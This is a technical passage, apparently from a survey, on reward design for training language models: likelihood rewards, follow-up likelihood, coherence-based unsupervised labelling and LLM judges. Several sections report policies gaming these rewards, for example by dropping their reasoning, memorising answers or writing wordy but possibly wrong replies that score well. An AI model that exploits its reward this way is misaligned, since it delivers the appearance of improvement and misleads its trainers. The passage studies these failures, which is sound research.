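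Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the first in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, under the name VeriFree. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the second in *RLPR* and argue for it with a three-token answer. The tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The third row below adds a good attempt, in which every token has probability 0.9.

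| Token probabilities | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.537 | −5.07 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0315 | 0.550 | −3.46 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.900 | −0.32 |

The products in the first two rows differ fivefold because of one token, while the means barely differ. Yu and colleagues conclude that the product is too sensitive, since a synonym can produce one improbable token. But training compares the attempts within a group. The gap between the two poor attempts is about 4% of the gap between the worst and best attempts under both the product and the mean, compared with 34% under the log-probability. The log-probability is therefore the most sensitive of the three in this example. The product's main problem is with long answers.

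Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, propose a fourth reward, JEPO, which scores $G$ attempts together:

$$r_{\text{group}}=\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi(a^*\mid x,z_i).$$

The aim is to raise the log of the policy's average probability of reaching the answer, where the average is taken over all the reasoning it might write. The log-probability reward maximizes only a lower bound on this goal, because the average of the logs is never higher than the log of the average (Jensen's inequality). Averaging the probabilities from several attempts before taking the log tightens the bound. Each attempt's credit is the group's score minus the group's score without that attempt.

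Suppose two attempts give the reference answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005. If each attempt's credit is its log-probability minus the other's, the credits are 4.6 and −4.6. With JEPO they are 3.9 and −0.7, so a failed attempt is penalized only slightly when another succeeds.

### When the probability can replace an answer checker

Suppose only one string counts as correct, and after some reasoning the policy assigns it a probability of 0.3. A program that checks sampled answers would give a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree would give 0.3 every time. The average is the same, so both rewards define the same objective, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the VeriFree update has no more variance than the update based on the checker.

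The equivalence fails when several strings are correct. If the reference is "8/5", and the policy gives that string a probability of 0.5 and "1.6" a probability of 0.4, the average reward is 0.9 with a checker that accepts both strings and 0.5 with VeriFree. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset and saw a slight improvement. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) instead has the policy write its own answer, and sets the reward to the expected probability of the reference answer given that answer. This allows partial credit for answers that agree with the reference in substance.

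Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields, keeping only those with answers of fewer than seven tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subject areas. It reached 65.9% when the reward came from a separate verifier model trained to compare answers with the reference. The two methods scored within half a point of each other at the two smaller model sizes. VeriFree therefore did about as well as the verifier without keeping a second model in memory.

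The reasoning ends with a tag that opens the answer. Pasting in a different answer after this tag can shift the token boundary, because the tag's last character can merge with whatever follows into a single token. Zhou and colleagues cut the text just before that character, and found that training became unstable when they cut after it.

For longer answers, the evidence for the mean is strong. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 77,000 non-mathematical questions with no limit on answer length. Its score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, rose from 41.4% to 55.4%. When they replaced the mean with the sequence likelihood, the model scored 33.5%, lower than before training. Across seven benchmarks, the model trained with the mean averaged 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for rule-based checking and 52.0% for General Reasoner, an earlier model trained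 with a verifier model. These gaps are small enough that the choice of training data and settings could matter as much as the reward.

Their method also subtracts the reference answer's score without reasoning, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Removing this step lowered TheoremQA accuracy by 2.7 points. Its stated purpose is to remove the effect of easy questions and predictable answers. With group-relative advantages, however, the subtraction cancels out because every attempt at a question has the same no-reasoning score. Only the clipping changes the update, because it gives zero reward to all reasoning that makes the answer less probable.

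### The scorer is usually the policy itself

In all these formulas $\pi$ is the policy, so the scorer changes as training proceeds. *DARL* (2026) describes this family of rewards as the model's own confidence in the reference answer, and traces it to an assumption that capable models can evaluate their own outputs. Because the scorer is changing too, the policy can earn more in two ways, as the gradient of the expected reward shows:

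$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[\,r(z)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla r(z)\,\big].$$

The first term makes reasoning that earned a high reward more likely. The second raises the reward directly by changing the scorer. For the log-probability reward, the second term is $\nabla\log\pi(a^*\mid x,z)$, which is the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer when it follows the policy's reasoning.

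Zhou and colleagues object that the second term can teach the policy to ignore its own reasoning. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the correct answer is 6, the term still trains the policy to write "6". VeriFree multiplies this term by the probability of the correct answer, so the term nearly vanishes after bad reasoning. RLPR leaves the term out of its update.

Experiments by Tang and colleagues partly support the objection. On short mathematical answers, JEPO worked best with a weight between 0 and 0.01 on the supervised term, and they suspect that larger weights led the model to memorize answers. On long proofs, a weight of about 1 worked best, and the model performed worse without the term. They suggest that the reasoning before a proof is only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof itself.

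So a rising reward during training doesn't show that the reasoning has improved. The policy may have learned the answers, or just their format. These studies also can't show how well a frozen base model would work as a scorer. Tang and colleagues and Kwiatkowski and colleagues start from instruction-tuned models, and even where training starts from a base model, the scorer is no longer that model after the first update.

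Yu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test with separate scorers. They took eight responses per question from another released model, had people mark each as right or wrong, and kept 100 questions that had both right and wrong responses. They measured each scorer by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. A rule-based checker scored 0.61 on general questions and 0.95 on mathematics, while a trained verifier model scored 0.69 and 0.92. Mean token probability beat the trained verifier on both sets, even when the scorer was Qwen2.5-0.5B. The sample is small, but a half-billion-parameter model needs very little compute, and the result suggests that recognizing where reasoning leads takes much less ability than doing the reasoning.

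### Comparing the rewards on short and long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared all four rewards in one setup, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Two datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), had short answers that a program can check. The other two, Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs), had long answers and no checker, with about 50,000 training examples each. The baselines were reinforcement learning with an exact-match checker and supervised fine-tuning on the answers without reasoning.

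On short answers, every reward worked with greedy decoding, where the model chooses its most probable token at each step. The figures are averages of two runs with groups of 32 attempts.

| Greedy accuracy (%) | Start | Checker | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 18.3 |
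| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 11.5 |

The paper says that all the likelihood rewards beat the checker at this group size. But log-probability does so in three of four rows, and most of the differences are small, so it is fair to read the rewards as tied.

When the model sampled its answer at random from its own probabilities, log-probability trailed the checker by 7 to 13 points in every row, while plain probability stayed within 2.1 points of it. The order reverses on perplexity, which is $e$ raised to minus the average log-probability per token of the reference answer. A perplexity of 3 is roughly equivalent to choosing among three equally likely tokens. For Llama on MATH, perplexity was 2.2 after training with log-probability, 7.1 with plain probability and 13.9 with the checker.

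Both results have the same cause. Raising the correct answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds almost nothing to a probability reward but adds 4.6 to a log-probability reward. A policy trained on log-probabilities therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer. Random sampling sometimes picks one of the less likely answers, while greedy decoding does not.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran JEPO only with groups of four. Under greedy decoding, they saw no strong difference between JEPO and plain log-probability, and they judge the extra complexity unjustified. But with sampled answers, JEPO scored 3.5 to 6 points higher in all four pairings of model and dataset, as one would expect from a reward that penalizes failed attempts only lightly.

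Long answers gave a different result. The table shows perplexity on the reference answers, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

| Perplexity (reasoning length) | Start | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 (474) | 3.62 (470) | 3.05 (9) | 3.04 (9) | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 (226) | 3.27 (225) | 2.78 (10) | 2.77 (5) | 2.77 |
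| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 (134) | 4.84 (59) | 2.59 (9) | 2.56 (14) | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 (84) | 3.66 (17) | 2.46 (15) | 2.44 (17) | 2.44 |

Plain probability failed because an exact match with a long text is almost impossible. A 200-token proof with an average log-probability of −1.3 per token, close to Llama's starting point, has a probability of about $10^{-113}$. If better reasoning lifts the average to −1.2, the total log-probability rises by 20, from −260 to −240, but the probability is still only about $10^{-104}$, and the policy learns nothing from that difference in probability.

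Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. Their comparison with plain probability supports this, but mean token probability came within 0.03 of log-probability on perplexity in every row and beat it by 3 to 4 points on sampled short answers. Log-probability training also optimizes almost exactly the perplexity of the reference answer. They did not check whether the proofs were valid or the Alpaca replies helpful.

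### Why the reasoning disappeared

On long answers, log-probability training matched supervised fine-tuning but did not beat it, because the policy stopped reasoning, as the bracketed lengths show. Several of the remaining tokens are just formatting, so the model was in effect answering directly, and nearly all of its learning came from the supervised term.

At the start of training, the models predicted a reference answer better straight after the question than after their own reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning from Llama for each of 100 questions, and found that longer reasoning on a given question tended to go with a lower log-probability for the answer. The correlation is slightly positive when all the proof questions are pooled, but the update compares attempts at the same question, so it favours shorter reasoning.

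On short mathematical answers, the reasoning also got shorter at first and then recovered, presumably because the model can't state the result of a calculation it hasn't done. With a proof, the model can work things out while writing it. The authors similarly suggest that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally, but also that useful long reasoning may take more training to find. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

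Three attempted fixes did not help. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning both preserved the length of the reasoning but lowered the log-probability of the answer. The third fix, which first trained the model to predict reference answers after its own reasoning, kept the reasoning at 100 to 200 tokens but still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

Tang and colleagues used JEPO to train 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which eventually assigned higher likelihood to held-out proofs than models trained with supervised fine-tuning did. They trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, which may explain why they had more success. Their test was again the likelihood of the reference proofs, so we don't know whether the models wrote better proofs.

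### Scoring the user's next remark

Most requests for advice or explanation have no reference answer. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, score instead how a user might react. They wrote 30 approving remarks and 30 complaints, divided equally among understanding, engagement and following instructions. "That makes perfect sense!" is one of the approvals, and "You didn't follow my instructions" is one of the complaints. With $F^+$ for the approvals and $F^-$ for the complaints, the score of a response $y$ is

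$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f\in F^+}\log p(f\mid x,y)-\frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f\in F^-}\log p(f\mid x,y).$$

Suppose approvals average −12 and complaints −15 after one response, and −9 and −10 after another. The second response makes every remark more probable, perhaps because it is chattier, but subtracting the complaint average from the approval average gives the first a higher score, 3 versus 1. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the scorer, average preference accuracy on eight benchmarks was 66.4% with both sets of remarks, 57.5% with complaints alone and 54.7% with approvals alone.

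The study also used the same models to score the same benchmarks by the likelihood of the response itself, so any difference in results comes from how the reward is computed.

| Average preference accuracy (%) | Likelihood of the response | Likelihood of the follow-up | Follow-up, after training on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.3 | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 56.7 | 63.6 | 70.0 |

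Follow-up likelihood has no built-in penalty for length, because it scores every response on the same 60 remarks. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the scorer on 100,000 written critiques, which GPT-3.5-Turbo had reworded to sound like a user talking, so that version now relies on outside feedback. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million preference pairs, still scored higher, at 76.3% on the seven benchmarks it had not trained on.

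A single complaint, "What are you trying to say?", did as well as the whole set, scoring 66.6%, although the authors chose it after seeing the benchmark results. The other best-performing remarks scored between 56.6% and 62.0%, so the score depends heavily on which remarks are used.

To train with the score, Zhang and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.7% to 33.2%, but Qwen's fell from 29.7% to 28.8%. With the fine-tuned Llama scorer, both models reached about 34%. In a matched run for Llama on a different set of prompts, the win rate was 41.4% with ArmoRM and 32.6% with the original follow-up score.

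The trained models also became wordier. GPT-4's ratings of their conciseness, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.69 to 3.23 for Llama and from 4.01 to 3.64 for Qwen. None of the 60 remarks is about whether the response is true, so a wrong answer can score well if it is clear and engaging.

Both scorers were instruction-tuned models, chosen because their training includes many high-quality conversations from which they could learn how users react to good and bad answers. A base model has also seen people reply to one another, in forums and comment threads, but the study did not test one.

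## Drawing preference labels from a base model's completions

The likelihood rewards described so far do not involve a judgment of whether a response is good. A base model may not give a judgment if asked directly, but it can complete a text that stops just before the verdict.

### Making the verdict the next word

Wen and colleagues label a preference by prompting a base model with a user's query, two responses, the line "Claim: Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the words "I think this Claim is". The label is either "True" or "False", whichever the model assigns the higher probability. The prompt can begin with other items that are already labeled, called few-shot examples. A prompt without them is called zero-shot.

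Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. They gave a pretrained model a few hand-written examples, then a conversation, a principle such as choosing the less harmful response, and two responses marked (A) and (B), followed by "The answer is:". The model labelled 182,831 pairs, each under one of 16 principles picked at random, and the labels helped train a preference model that supplied the reward.

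The labels were the probabilities of (A) and (B), rescaled to sum to 1. If (A) has a log-probability of −1.2 and (B) has −2.3, their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10, so the labels are 0.75 and 0.25. Training on these fractions worked much better than rounding them to 1 and 0. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the fractions are fairly well calibrated, meaning that options given 75% are right about 75% of the time. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) again took its labels from a model without fine-tuning.

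### Why the examples matter

Without examples, the labels can be close to useless. Wen and colleagues tested pretrained Llama 3.1 models on three tasks, using the 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two.

| Dataset | Claim to label | Training examples | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | An answer to a question that invites a common misconception is correct | 2,560 | 60% |
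| GSM8K verification | A solution to a school mathematics problem is correct | 2,560 | 48% |
| Alpaca | One reply is more helpful and harmless than another | 2,048 | 50% |

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues noticed in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the prompts ended with a space, which may have lowered these figures. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so text that already ends in a space is more likely to continue with a number. Removing the trailing space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and few-shot accuracy somewhat more.

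Examples can help even when their labels are random. Shrivastava and colleagues found that on Alpaca, one example with a random label brought accuracy within a point of the level reached with correct labels. Four examples with random labels added about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. Much of the benefit therefore comes from showing the model what kind of task it has to do. But on GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels, while it reached about 68% with 16 correctly labelled examples.

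The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Wen and colleagues found that labels from their method worked much better as examples than randomly altered labels of equal accuracy. Random errors obscure the rule the examples share. If the errors all favour longer answers, the examples still follow a clear rule, but it differs slightly from the intended one.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

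Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that make good examples for one another. Let $D$ be a set of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Its mutual predictability is

$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_i\log p\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big).$$

For each term, the base model predicts one claim's label, using all the other labelled claims as examples. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can recognize.

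Labelling everything "True" would also be very predictable, so ICM adds simple logical checks. Two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. With $c=1$ for two labels that contradict each other and $c=0$ otherwise, the combined score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\sum_i\sum_j c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j),$$

where $\alpha$ usually starts at 50. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

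1. Choose about eight claims at random, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical link to claims already labelled. The search can also return to an old claim and correct it.
3. Give the claim whichever label the base model finds more probable after reading the current examples.
4. Repair contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try each consistent combination of labels and adopt the best one if it raises the score.
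5. Keep the new set if its score is higher than before. If the score has dropped by $d$, keep it with probability $\exp(-d/T)$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A drop of 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted at first and about a 2% chance by the thousandth step, so the search can recover from early mistakes but becomes less likely to accept a worse solution. Starting with random labels on every claim often leaves the search stuck in a poor solution. Starting with eight wrong labels is much less harmful and lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately.

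In a toy case, one user asks how to boil an egg; response A explains how and B insults the user. Another asks how to mend a puncture; C explains how and D changes the subject. The four claims are A>B, B>A, C>D and D>C, where ">" means "is better than". We assume that exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be true, and that the model gives each label the probability shown after reading the other three. The double sum counts every contradictory pair twice.

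| Labels for A>B, B>A, C>D, D>C | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability | Contradiction penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, False, True, True | 0.75 | −1.15 | 2 | −59.5 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

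Suppose the search has labelled the first three claims True, False and True, for a score of −24.4, and then labels D>C True. This contradicts C>D, and the score drops to −59.5. The repair step tries both consistent ways to label the pair. Making C>D true gives −21.1 and making D>C true gives −183.3, so it picks the first. This score is higher than −24.4, so the search keeps all four labels.

The last row shows why the repair step is needed. Labelling everything True scores higher than the right answer, because $\alpha=50$ makes a small gain in predictability outweigh four points of penalty. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions. Without the logical checks, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on Alpaca, but rarely did on TruthfulQA.

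The second row labels the worse response as better each time, but it is just as consistent as the first, so logic alone can't separate them. The method selects the first row only because the base model associates "better" more strongly with "helpful". The method depends on such associations from pretraining.

### Comparison with gold and human labels

On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, ICM labels worked as well as gold labels, which the benchmarks treat as correct. On Alpaca, they clearly beat crowdworkers' labels. ICM labels beat zero-shot chat models by a large margin on all three tasks.

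Two of these results need qualifying. Alpaca's training set has only one human label per pair, whereas each test label is the majority of four. ICM therefore beat single, noisy judgements, which is easier than beating careful human labelling. On TruthfulQA, Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the consistency rule uses the gold labels, since it requires answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their gold labels match. If the model correctly labels one answer false, the rule can correct its labels for several others, so this result isn't fully unsupervised.

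Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a task that people do badly. They showed the model two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. ICM reached 80%, the same as gold labels, while five human annotators reached 60%. The annotators' labels for the training examples were only 53.8% accurate, so a model trained on them would have learned mostly noise. However, Shrivastava and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy of about 75% on this task, 10 points above the figure in the original study. If that is right, the base model could already come close to ICM's accuracy without ICM.

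### Replications and simpler methods

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the search with the official code, although Wen and colleagues confirmed their settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell sharply to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked near 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would require the true labels, which an unsupervised method does not have.

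Their own, simpler method did reproduce most of the gains. It labels some examples zero-shot, uses those labels as few-shot examples for the next batch, and repeats, resolving contradictions in favor of the most confident label. In few-shot prompts, the method closed 83% to 100% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with gold labels. With fine-tuning, it closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on gold labels. The finding that base models can label these datasets well looks solid, but the elaborate search may be unnecessary.

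The simpler method also uses much less compute. Each ICM step has to predict every existing label again, so ICM's total compute grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on four H200 GPUs, while the simpler method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained around 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They did not test ICM at this size. They argue that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, whereas labels it generates itself can only elicit abilities it already has.

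### Training a reward model and an assistant

Reward modelling needs thousands of long examples, too many to fit in one prompt, so Wen and colleagues replaced the few-shot examples with fine-tuning. The base model first labels all the data. They then split the data into several parts and relabel each part with a model fine-tuned on the others. Within each group of linked claims, the most confident label determines the others. Once every part has new labels, they repeat the cycle. This procedure is closer to Shrivastava and colleagues' simple method than to the original search.

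A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by the Claude 4 Sonnet base model averaged 79% on RewardBench, and one using Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 69%. For Sonnet, the 5,000 unsupervised labels beat 512 production-grade human labels by 6%, but 5,000 human labels did better on average. The difference was clearest on the hard chat and debiased mathematics sets, where the human-supervised Sonnet model scored 66% and most of the other models scored near chance.

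Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant by reinforcement learning against the unsupervised Sonnet reward model. This assistant did better on chat and safety than one trained with human labels, but worse on mathematics and code. The weaker results matter somewhat less, since programs can often check answers in mathematics and code but not in conversation.

An earlier version of the experiment, which used smaller models, gave more favourable results. The unsupervised reward model scored 75.0%, compared with 72.2% for the human-supervised one, and the assistant trained with it won 60% of direct comparisons against the human-supervised assistant. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% against the same baseline, so both experimental assistants were much weaker than the released model. A production reward model decided the winners, so the 60% measures how often that model scored the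 unsupervised assistant's response higher.

### Preferences the base model does not know

Wen and colleagues designed a task that ICM should fail. They built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem always mentioned the sun, and asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The rule is trivial once stated, but nothing in pretraining connects a poem's quality with the sun.

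Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of such failures. They define the coherence of a set of labels as the log-probability that the model gives to the whole set, adding one label at a time:

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The most coherent labels are those to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. Qiu and colleagues prove that the accuracy guarantee is strongest when the model's predictions closely match the process that generated the true labels. In the poem task, the two don't match at all. The theorem applies only approximately to ICM, because ICM predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

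Widely shared moral judgements are an easier case. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to four open-weight base models. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model on a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers. On the ETHICS benchmark, the smaller Llama's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two situations are. ETHICS excludes items on which annotators disagreed, so it can't be used to test how ICM handles contested questions.

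Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model on ICM labels for Norm Bank. Its accuracy was 71.3% to 75.4%, close to that of its human-supervised counterpart, and the policy trained against it won 71.7% of comparisons with the policy trained on human labels.

Their test of social bias is harder to interpret. It pairs human rights with 213 social groups and counts an error when a model fails to affirm that a group has a right. Base models failed in 11.97% of cases, chat models in 9.85% and ICM in 4.1%. But ICM labels the statements together and favours predictable patterns, so it inherently tends to give every group the same answer. Some "errors" may also be accurate descriptions, such as denying that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country.

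A more serious problem arises when a dataset contains a pattern that is more salient to the model than the one the developer wants. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had base models label politicians' statements as factually correct or incorrect. Under nearly every method, the labels followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The study used the less compute-intensive repeated few-shot method in place of ICM, so it is indirect evidence about ICM. But ICM also rewards any pattern that makes the labels predict one another, including political leaning.

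Canavan and colleagues then mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions with no objectively right answer. All the unsupervised methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics, whereas a good method would give the opinions middling scores. A reward model trained on such labels would learn one side of a dispute as if it were fact.

One remedy is to name the group whose values are in question, which turns a contested judgement into a prediction that a survey can check. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) do this in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, using claims such as "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'". They ran ICM on a base model and gave the resulting labels as examples to its instruction-tuned version. Across 13 countries, the tuned model predicted the most common survey answer 71.7% of the time, compared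 with 71.2% using gold labels and 63.9% with no examples. Only the largest of the six models tested fully matched gold labels on this dataset.

The averages hide large differences between countries. Accuracy did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that groups who appear little in the pretraining text benefit least. For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, they tried adding four human labels, one in each of four separate searches, on the question where ICM was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, whereas four labels on randomly chosen questions gave only 42%. Such a large jump from one label per search also suggests that the search is unstable, and the experiment used a single random seed. If base models are as confident about political opinions as Canavan and colleagues found, choosing questions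 by uncertainty will also miss some of those that most need a human answer.

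## Asking an instruction-tuned model for a verdict

Unlike a base model, an instruction-tuned model can answer a direct question about a response, and its answer can serve as the reward. Building such a reward requires deciding what to ask, which criteria to state, whether the judge reasons before answering, whether it sees a reference answer, and how to turn its output into a number.

### Origins in AI feedback

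Constitutional AI also used a tuned judge. To have the judge reason step by step, Bai and colleagues replaced the pretrained model with an assistant trained to be helpful, because the assistant wrote better reasoning.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested chat models as general-purpose judges. They used MT-Bench, their benchmark of 80 multi-turn questions, and votes they collected from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

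Later that year, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human labels in training. An instruction-tuned PaLM 2 model labelled pairs of responses. The labels were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train a policy. Human evaluators preferred the policy's summaries to those of the supervised fine-tuned model 71% of the time. The figure was 73% for a policy trained on human labels, and the difference was not statistically significant.

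Lee and colleagues then dropped the reward model and trained directly on the judge's ratings from 1 to 10. With judges of the same size, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those trained with a reward model 60% of the time, possibly because a reward model learns from the early policy's responses and becomes less accurate as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback later spread from pairwise labels to rewards based on written rubrics.

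### Rating, comparing or checking

A judge can rate one response on a scale, pick the better of two, or label an answer correct or incorrect. When the policy writes many responses to each prompt, rating them takes far fewer calls than comparing every pair. Eight responses need 8 ratings but 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Using both orders is advisable because judges are often biased towards whichever response comes first.

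Comparing responses works better than rating them separately when they are close in quality. Zheng and colleagues warn that separate ratings can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Ratings can also bunch together, which leaves few usable differences between responses in a group. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which used judges on research-level mathematics, GPT-OSS models spread their ratings across much of a 1-to-10 scale, while Qwen3-235B-A22B put most of its ratings near 10.

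Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, put all the responses in one prompt and have the judge score each from 1 to 10. This lets the judge compare responses without a separate call for every pair.

A yes-or-no question suits tasks with a definite answer. It gives no partial credit, so a solution with one mistake at the end gets the same written verdict as nonsense.

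### Writing the criteria

Lee and colleagues compared a short prompt, which essentially asked which response was better, with detailed instructions like those given to human raters. The detailed instructions raised agreement with human preferences from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries, but changed it by less than a point on helpfulness and harmlessness. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness, and eight of them lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Unlike a base model, a tuned model can usually learn the task from the instructions alone.

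The criteria can also vary with the request. Liu and colleagues had models write their own principles for each question before judging. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed (76.1% to 75.9%), while Gemma-2-27B's rose from 59.1% to 64.0%. With filtered principles, GPT-4o reached 77.8% and Gemma-2-27B reached 68.0%. The filter kept principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict according to the benchmark's labels. The filtered results show how much good criteria could help, but a developer without labels could not use this filter.

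### Reasoning and reference answers

Zheng and colleagues tested both options on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 two answers to each in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. It did so in 6 cases when it reasoned first and in 3 when it saw a reference answer. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. Although the test used only ten questions, the drop from 14 to 3 is large.

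If the dataset has no reference answer, the judge can write one before it reads the responses, but it may get the answer wrong. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark of difficult response pairs, GPT-4o used this method and picked the better response only 56.6% of the time.

### Three ways to read the score

The simplest reward is the written verdict. The training code finds the rating or the "Yes" in the judge's text and discards everything else.

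The second option uses the probability of "Yes". If $q(\text{Yes})$ is the total probability of all tokens that express a yes, such as "Yes" and "YES", and $q(\text{No})$ is the same for no, the normalized probability is

$$p_{\text{yes}}=\frac{q(\text{Yes})}{q(\text{Yes})+q(\text{No})}.$$

Bai and colleagues applied the same rescaling to the options (A) and (B). *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the written verdict as a one-bit version of the rescaled probability. Responses that score 0.75 and 0.98 both get a written "Yes".

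For ratings, the corresponding method is to take the mean of the judge's probability distribution over scores:

$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{10}k\,P(k\mid x,y).$$

Lee and colleagues used this formula for their direct reward, and *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the same weighted sum. In the following example, the judge's most likely score is the same for two responses.

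| Probability of each score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Response B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6.3 |

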